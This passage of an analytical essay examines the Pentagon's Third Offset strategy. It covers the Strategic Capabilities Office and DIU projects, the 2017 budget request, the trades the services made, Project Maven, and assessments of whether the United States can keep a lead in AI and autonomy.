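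The SM-6 missile is the best documented case of SCO giving an existing weapon a new mission. The Navy designed it to shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Navy had turned from fighting other fleets to striking targets on land, and its destroyers and cruisers carried mostly land-attack and defensive missiles in their launch tubes. Their remaining anti-ship missiles were all versions of the Harpoon, which had a shorter range than newer Russian and Chinese weapons. SCO modified the SM-6 to hit ships as well, and Carter told the Senate in March 2016 that a full test had succeeded that January.

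The same budget request included $597 million for 125 SM-6 missiles in fiscal year 2017, and $2.9 billion for 625 over five years. SCO can't take credit for the whole order, because the Navy needed the missile for air defence anyway. The new role gave captains more choice about how to use their missiles, but a ship has a fixed number of launch tubes, and an SM-6 fired at an enemy ship is no longer available to stop an incoming missile.

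In October 2016 Carter revealed a similar project for the Army. SCO was adding an existing seeker, the part of a missile that finds the target, to a missile built to hit targets on land. The Army could then fire it from the coast at moving ships up to 300 kilometres away, threatening an opponent's ships much as China's missiles threatened American carriers.

SCO relied more on commercial technology for its swarming drones, called Perdix, which it built largely from commercial components and 3D-printed parts. In a 2015 exercise in Alaska, a fighter released them while flying at nine-tenths of the speed of sound. In October 2016 SCO released 103 of them from fighters and flew them together, the largest such swarm at the time. The drones were close to what Hagel had asked for in Simi Valley, but Carter could point only to demonstrations of them, while the SM-6 had a large order. The successful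 demonstrations left open whether a swarm could find and damage a defended target while an opponent jammed its communications.

SCO's budget grew quickly. Carter gave it as $140 million in fiscal year 2014 and asked Congress for $845 million for 2017. Gentile and colleagues cite a slightly lower starting figure, $125 million, and $530 million for 2016. The 2017 request for SCO was almost 19 times the one for DIUx, though DIUx could also draw on its customers' money. Most of SCO's work was classified, which is why Carter called it "an office that we don't often talk about". The Pentagon had chosen to reveal the projects he described, perhaps partly to deter China and Russia, so they may not be typical.

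### Small successes as a method

Gentile and colleagues judge that DIUx's projects produced useful technology and met real needs, but that none amounted to the "profound paradigm shift" that the name Third Offset suggests. Shah largely agreed about the products, but saw "the real value" in showing the Pentagon that it could buy quickly from new suppliers. He said the Pentagon would have rejected a project costing billions, so DIUx chose smaller ones to "put some wins on the board". SCO took a similar approach because, late in the Obama administration, it was easier to get money for upgrades than for major new programmes.

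Work had drawn much the same lesson from Perry's gradual approach in the 1970s. But Perry's steps all served one purpose, to stop a Soviet armoured attack, while DIUx worked on whatever its customers would pay for, from drones for the SEALs to data on computer attacks. Requiring customers to contribute ensured that somebody wanted each product. It also favoured problems for which commanders already had a budget, and these were unlikely to lead to a new way of fighting. SCO's public projects were closer to Perry's example because several dealt with the same problem, enemy ships and missiles.

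Small successes led to bigger ones to some extent, as Shah's view implied they would. James Mattis, Carter's successor, supported DIUx, and in August 2018 the Pentagon dropped "Experimental" from its name to show that it was permanent. The services created similar offices, such as the Air Force's AFWERX and the Navy's NavalX. Some analysts thought DIUx was the Third Offset's real innovation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Next for the Third Offset Strategy?* (2017).

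DIU itself was less satisfied. In 2023 it said its prototypes had shown that commercial technology could solve military problems, but had had limited effect. It blamed this partly on the Pentagon's difficulty in buying new technology in large quantities, which DIU was poorly placed to fix. The $1.7 billion in prototype agreements over eight years was less than 1 per cent of what Carter requested for research and procurement in 2017 alone. Small projects allowed the office to survive and encouraged others to copy it, as Shah had hoped, but they did not change how the Pentagon bought most of its weapons.

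### The two offices in 2025 and 2026

Both offices outlasted the Third Offset. Carter made SCO permanent in November 2016. In 2019 Michael Griffin, the under secretary for research and engineering, reportedly tried to move it into DARPA. Other senior officials objected that extra layers of oversight would slow it down. Congress blocked the move and put SCO under the deputy secretary of defense. Jay Dryer was its director in December 2023 (Lyson, 2023, *Jay Dryer, Director of the Strategic Capabilities Office, Keynotes the 10th Annual*).

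DIU has changed more. In August 2023 it announced that it would concentrate on the military's most critical needs and on getting products into use in large numbers. Congress supported the change, and that December it made the director report to the secretary of defense again, after five years under a lower-ranking official. Funding for DIU and two smaller offices it absorbed rose from $185 million in fiscal year 2023 to $983 million in 2024, the last year GAO covers. Congress added about $589 million of the 2024 total to the Pentagon's request to put products into service. As of September 2024, DIU had still not set measurable goals for the new phase.

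Its leadership has been less stable. Doug Beck, the director since 2023, resigned in August 2025. Albon (2025) reported in *Defense Innovation Unit head Doug Beck resigns* that the circumstances were unclear. Owen West took over in 2026. Bennet (2026), in *New DIU Director Owen West Leading Agency's Tech Priority Realignment*, lists DIU's seven priorities at the time as autonomy, space, human systems, emerging technologies, artificial intelligence, cyber and energy. West reduced them to drones, autonomous warfare and "kill webs", networks that connect many sensors to many weapons. This gave DIU a narrower military focus than it had under Shah. In September 2026, DIU announced plans for a contract to help startups get security clearances faster (Vincent, 2026, *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*).

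At the end of September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new military command for autonomous warfare. After only a short time at DIU, West went on leave to help set up the command and run the Pentagon's office for unmanned systems, according to *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'* (Vincent, 2026). West's deputy Travis Metz, a former venture capital investor who had led a billion-dollar drone programme, became acting director and reports directly to Hegseth.

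## The 2017 budget and what became of the strategy

DIUx and SCO could find useful technology, but Work had to decide which technologies might give the United States an advantage over China and Russia. Hagel had named five fields in November 2014. Over the next year, Work settled on two closely related fields, autonomy and artificial intelligence. Hasik describes an early argument in the Pentagon between officials who wanted more long-range precision weapons, which the United States already understood well, and others who wanted something entirely new in AI.

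The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, published its *Summer Study on Autonomy* in June 2016, but Work was citing the findings months earlier. According to Gentile and colleagues, the board found that autonomous systems could ease many of the military's operational problems. The study convinced Work that autonomy would be a key part of any new offset, and perhaps the most important part.

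Work presented the result in November 2015 at the forum where Hagel had launched the initiative a year before. He said every member of the study had told him "we can't prove it, but we believe we are at an inflection point", according to the Department of Defense transcript, *Reagan Defense Forum*. Five months later in Brussels, he left out the caveat and said that, according to the board, AI had "turned that corner" (*Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*).

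Work also took confidence from how often three separate efforts agreed. SCO was looking for improvements within five years, a set of investment reviews covered the next ten, and the LRRDPP looked 20 years ahead or more. He said they agreed 70 to 75 per cent of the time. But they were working on the same problem for the same leaders, so some agreement was likely whether or not they were right.

### Five ways to combine people and machines

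Work called his main idea "human-machine collaboration and combat teaming". In the November speech he divided it into five parts:

- Learning machines respond to attacks that come too fast for people, such as a computer attack, jamming, or a missile arriving at six times the speed of sound.
- In human-machine collaboration, a computer helps a person make a better decision sooner. Work's example was the F-35 fighter, which collects and analyses data from its sensors and displays the result in the pilot's helmet.
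- Assisted human operations give troops tools for the task in front of them, such as wearable electronics and combat apps. Work also wanted a robot, not a soldier, to go first through a breach within ten years.
- Human-machine combat teaming pairs crewed and uncrewed systems. In Breaking Defense's *DepSecDef Work Details 2017 Budget* (2016), Work imagines an aircraft dropping 30 of SCO's Perdix drones as it approaches an air defence system. The drones would then form their own network.
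- Autonomous weapons carry out part of an attack without a person directing them. Work gave no example, but SCO's project to put sensors on bombs so that they could find targets better was a modest step in that direction.

All five would share one network. In Brussels, Work used the British air defences of 1940 to explain such a "battle network". Radar and lookouts found German bombers, command posts linked by telephone decided where to send the defenders, and fighters and guns attacked. Work expected AI to speed up each step. According to Gentile and colleagues, he believed China and Russia now planned to win by attacking the American network, instead of relying mainly on destroying ships and aircraft. The side that understood the battle better and decided faster would have the advantage.

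The Army had already tried to build a force around a network of this kind. Future Combat Systems, the programme Gates cancelled in 2009, was to connect 14 crewed and uncrewed systems so that commanders could see and act first. Hasik cites a 2008 independent review that called the network's stability and its ability to grow "an unresolved technical challenge". In 2017 the Army still had not met its goals for battlefield radios. Better AI might reduce how much data the network has to carry, but the force would still need radio links that survive jamming.

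Work promised in Brussels that AI would not make independent decisions to use lethal force. That is easy to guarantee for a display in a pilot's helmet but much harder for a weapon that has lost contact with its operator.

In September 2016, according to Hasik, Work said "it drives me crazy" when people equated the Third Offset with AI and autonomy. But in Brussels he had called advances in those two fields the strategy's "technological sauce".

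### The request of February 2016

The fiscal year 2017 budget request was the first large public test of whether the Pentagon would fund these ideas. A senior official told Defense News (2016) that it included $3.6 billion for the Third Offset in 2017 and $18 billion over the five-year Future Years Defense Program. Inside Defense reported the same totals, with a breakdown from the department, and added that more than $6 billion of the money was for classified work.

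The summary chapter of the Department of Defense's *Overview* (2016) describes the Defense Innovation Initiative in one sentence and gives no budget figure for it. Mike McCord, the Pentagon's comptroller, said "there is not a tag in our budget system" for the Third Offset. The $18 billion was therefore officials' own total for the programmes they thought belonged to it.

Other figures measured different things. Defense News reported $35 million for 2017 until the official explained that this covered only science and technology, the early stages of research. In December 2015, Work had spoken of $12 billion to $15 billion for wargaming, experiments and demonstrations. Defense Daily's *DoD Pledges Roughly $13 Billion For Third Offset Strategy Wargaming, Experimentation* reported this as spending for 2017 alone, but the sum probably covered five years. Katherine Blakeley, a budget analyst at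 CSBA, told Maucione (2016) that she expected the same amount over five years.

The areas the official listed to Defense News total only $11.7 billion. The missing $6.3 billion matches the classified share Inside Defense reported.

| Area | Five-year plan | Share of $18 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-access/area denial | $3.0 billion | 17% |
| Submarines and undersea warfare | $3.0 billion | 17% |
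| Human-machine collaboration and teaming | $3.0 billion | 17% |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | $1.7 billion | 9% |
| Guided munitions | $0.5 billion | 3% |
| Wargaming, tests of concepts and demonstrations | $0.5 billion | 3% |
| Not itemised, probably classified | $6.3 billion | 35% |

The Third Offset's share of the $582.7 billion the Pentagon requested for 2017 was about 0.6 per cent, equal to 5 per cent of the $71.8 billion requested for research and development. Work's "big idea" received about a sixth of the five-year money, unless the classified part contained more of it. The plan averaged $3.6 billion a year, the same as the amount for the first year. Hagel had said that the initiative's effect on the budget would grow as it matured, but these totals included no overall growth before 2022.

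Much of the $3.6 billion was not new. An Air Force official told Inside Defense that a large part of the service's share came from work already under way. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted by the Niskanen Center, found a mixture of small new research programmes, classified work and existing projects that the Pentagon had sped up. None of these sources gave a figure for the new money. Blakeley counted only the fields she thought defined the strategy, such as human-machine teaming and semi-autonomous weapons, and got about $1 billion for 2017. Work defined the strategy more broadly, saying that it included the F-35 and the new long-range bomber, though both began before it.

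Relabelling existing work can be legitimate. Perry and Brown had also built on research that others had started, and a project that already has staff and a contract can use extra money sooner than a new one. But the relabelling means that the $18 billion doesn't measure how much the Pentagon changed its plans because of the Third Offset.

Work told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon needed "another year of really thinking" before it made "any firm bets". The 2017 money would pay for demonstrations, and the next administration could decide which to turn into weapons. His model was Assault Breaker, the 1982 demonstration that had persuaded many people of what guided weapons could do. He also pointed out that, 15 years after the Second Offset began, only a small part of the US force in the Gulf War could fire guided munitions. The Third Offset could likewise start small and still matter later.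 However, the Second Offset's slow start did less harm because the Soviet Union did not have similar weapons, while US opponents already had them when the Third Offset began.

The rest of the request was cautious too. It gave slightly less to procurement in the base budget than in 2016 and slightly more to operations and maintenance (Congressional Research Service, 2016). The Pentagon asked for $12.5 billion for science and technology, $500 million less than Congress had provided the year before.

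The budget had no line for the Third Offset. Congress decided funding for individual accounts and programmes, so there is no official enacted total to compare with the $3.6 billion.

### Ships, squadrons and brigades

The services could support new technology in principle but object to what they might have to give up for it. Gentile and colleagues report that the services feared losing brigades, aircraft squadrons and ships. General Paul Selva, who followed Winnefeld as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recalled that Work thought the services "were too focused on capacity", meaning the size of their forces.

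Work prevailed most clearly with the Navy, which needed 308 ships but planned to build up to 321. According to Work, it could afford that many only by buying fewer aircraft, advanced missiles, undersea drones and electronic warfare systems. The 2017 plan cut the total number of Littoral Combat Ships, which are small and lightly armed, and the frigates based on them from 52 to 40. Part of the savings would pay for upgrading destroyers and adding missile tubes to submarines. The Navy would also convert all its Tomahawk land-attack missiles to hit ships 1,000 nautical miles away.

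The Air Force made the opposite trade. In 2015 it proposed to shrink temporarily from 54 fighter squadrons to 49 by retiring the A-10, a slow aircraft built to destroy Soviet tanks, and to use the savings to buy F-35s faster. Congress refused twice. The Pentagon then agreed to keep the A-10 until F-35 squadrons could replace it one for one. "We took a little modernization to get back squadrons," Work said. The Army also gave up some modernisation to pay for training and readiness. Two of the three military departments therefore moved money away from modernisation in the first budget that gave the Third Offset a public total.

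There was a good case for doing so. Work himself said that the Air Force needed 54 squadrons because of the war against the Islamic State and the Russian threat in Europe. Modern air defences were much more likely to shoot down an A-10 than an F-35, but the A-10 could still bomb the Islamic State, and a prototype could not take its place.

Jim McCarthy, a retired officer who had worked on the Navy's resources, defended the Navy to the RAND historians. He said it accepted Work's argument and was already developing long-range missiles, better sensors and uncrewed vessels, but also had to operate and maintain its existing fleet. To modernise much faster, it would have had to "stop doing something". Britain's Royal Navy had done that when it temporarily abandoned most of its naval aviation, partly to free money for F-35s and the new carriers they would fly from. The US Navy had no similar permission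 to drop a mission, and Work could not give it that permission alone, since presidents and regional commanders kept asking for ships. The services did resist, but they were also responding to demands that the Third Offset had not reduced.

### Project Maven and the end of the label

Work remained deputy secretary for the first six months of the Trump administration. On 26 April 2017 he created the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven. Drones over Iraq and Syria were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and Maven used AI to sort through it. This was human-machine collaboration as Work had defined it. Gentile and colleagues credit the project with improving the Pentagon's use of AI in a wide range of systems. However, it began with an easy case, because the Islamic State could not seriously disrupt the American network, as China or Russia would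 try to do.

Google worked on Maven, but in spring 2018 many of its employees protested against taking part in "the business of war", and the company became reluctant to continue. Gentile and colleagues call this a blow to the Pentagon's plan to rely on civilian technology companies. When the moderator of the 2015 forum described relations with Silicon Valley as "a dysfunctional marriage at best", Work had already agreed that without the Valley's help "we will fail in this endeavor". Maven outlasted the protest, but the dispute showed that a company with a large civilian market could turn the Pentagon down.

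By then the Third Offset was losing its sponsors. James Mattis, who became defense secretary in January 2017, told Selva that it was a way to get capabilities on which to build new strategies, not a strategy itself. He kept the aim of getting information to the right people at the right time but dropped the name. Work left in July 2017. His successor, Patrick Shanahan, a former Boeing executive, chaired the ACDP only once, and the panel last met in June or July 2018.

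Many of Work's ideas survived in the National Defense Strategy that Mattis issued in 2018. It declared that "inter-state strategic competition, not terrorism, is now the primary concern" of US national security, and called China a strategic competitor. Hagel's memo had left out this point, which was the first item on Work's June 2014 list. The strategy also emphasized AI and autonomy and acknowledged that private companies were producing much of the new technology.

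Elbridge Colby, then a senior Pentagon strategy official, told the RAND historians that the department "could not have had the NDS without the Third Offset", though he thought the 2018 National Defense Strategy (NDS) was broader and less focused on technology. Russia's war in Ukraine, China's island-building and a new president who had campaigned on confronting China over trade also encouraged the change in strategy. Gentile and colleagues accept that nobody can show a direct link between the Third Offset and the NDS, and that the change might have come anyway.

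### RAND's three measures

Gentile and colleagues propose three ways to judge the Third Offset: whether it offset Chinese and Russian capabilities, whether the 2018 strategy adopted its principles, and whether it helped the Pentagon work with Silicon Valley. They finished their research in November 2020 and found it too early to judge the first, but they consider the Third Offset a success on the other two.

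Work himself used the first standard. He said in November 2015 that offset strategies were about "one thing and one thing alone", a conventional deterrent strong enough to make war with a great power very unlikely. Adopting the right principles could help build such a deterrent, but a strategy document alone does not deter anyone. Selva worried that even the adoption of these principles might not last, because a later defense secretary could leave them out of a new strategy. DIUx's contracts support RAND's verdict on cooperation with Silicon Valley, while the Google dispute counts against it.

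The evidence behind the verdict is also one-sided. The historians relied heavily on interviews with participants, most of whom had reason to think well of the effort. Many of the original documents were on hard drives and servers that were difficult to reach, and those the historians did see came mostly from a few people in the secretary's office and from participants' private files. The historians acknowledge this and write that their history is not an audit. It is strong evidence of what Work's circle wanted and how they went about it, but much weaker evidence of how far they changed minds outside it.

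### Could the United States keep a lead in AI?

Hasik doubts that the United States chose the right technology. An offset needs a field in which one side excels and the other can't catch up. American software companies led the world, but Chinese engineers could buy or study much of the same commercial technology.

He also asks whether AI addresses the original problem, the large salvos of missiles that China could fire at bases and ships. Faster computers can help a crew decide which missile to shoot at first, but they don't give a ship more interceptors, and each interceptor often costs more than the missile it destroys. Lasers and railguns, which fire projectiles with electricity, might solve both problems, though Hasik admits that their supporters have promised a breakthrough for about 50 years. SCO was taking a more modest approach, adapting a projectile designed for the railgun so that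 ordinary Army and Navy guns could shoot down missiles.

Hasik worries most that China could offset the United States. AI could make guided weapons better at finding and hitting concentrated forces. If both sides had such weapons, US forces, with their large bases and carriers, would be the better targets. He compares the danger to what happened after Britain launched the battleship HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906. The ship made every older battleship obsolescent, including Britain's own, which gave Germany some hope of catching up.

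Work had answers to part of this. He told the 2015 forum that he did not expect "an enduring 40-year advantage", and in Brussels he accepted that rivals would be "fast followers", so the United States would have to keep moving first. He thought it could, because American officers were used to acting on their own initiative, while an authoritarian state would have to change its military, and eventually its society, to fight the same way.

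Work also cited the years between the world wars, a better precedent than the first two offsets because it fits a technology that both sides can buy. Every major power then knew about aircraft, radios and tanks, and the advantage went to those who learned to combine them. The US Navy's carrier crews experimented constantly and won at Midway six months after the United States entered the war. Its submarine force had not prepared for attacks on merchant shipping, and Work said it needed two years to recover. In this precedent, success depended on experiments and new concepts, which together with demonstrations received about 4 per cent of the itemised five-year money.

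But being first may not be enough. China would fight near its own coast, while American forces would have to cross an ocean, so China could sink ships or close airfields for long enough to win even with slightly worse AI. Hasik would therefore avoid the contest near China's coast and block its sea trade from a distance, which needs no new technology. Walton (2016), in *Securing the Third Offset Strategy*, includes a long blockade in his own plan for defending Taiwan, but argues that the United States must also be able to stop an invasion directly, because a blockade works slowly and Taiwan might fall first.

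Walton cites a 2015 RAND forecast that, on current trends, Asia would see "a progressively receding frontier of U.S. dominance" over the next five to 15 years, or from 2020 to 2030. In 2026 the Pentagon was still pursuing Work's main idea through DIU's narrower priorities and Hegseth's new command for autonomous warfare. These steps support Work's judgement that autonomy would matter, but almost eleven years after his speech, the United States was still setting up the organisations on which he had said its advantage would depend. Whether it is ahead of China depends on how well each side's network would hold up while the other jammed and attacked it, and the two countries have never fought a war that would test this.
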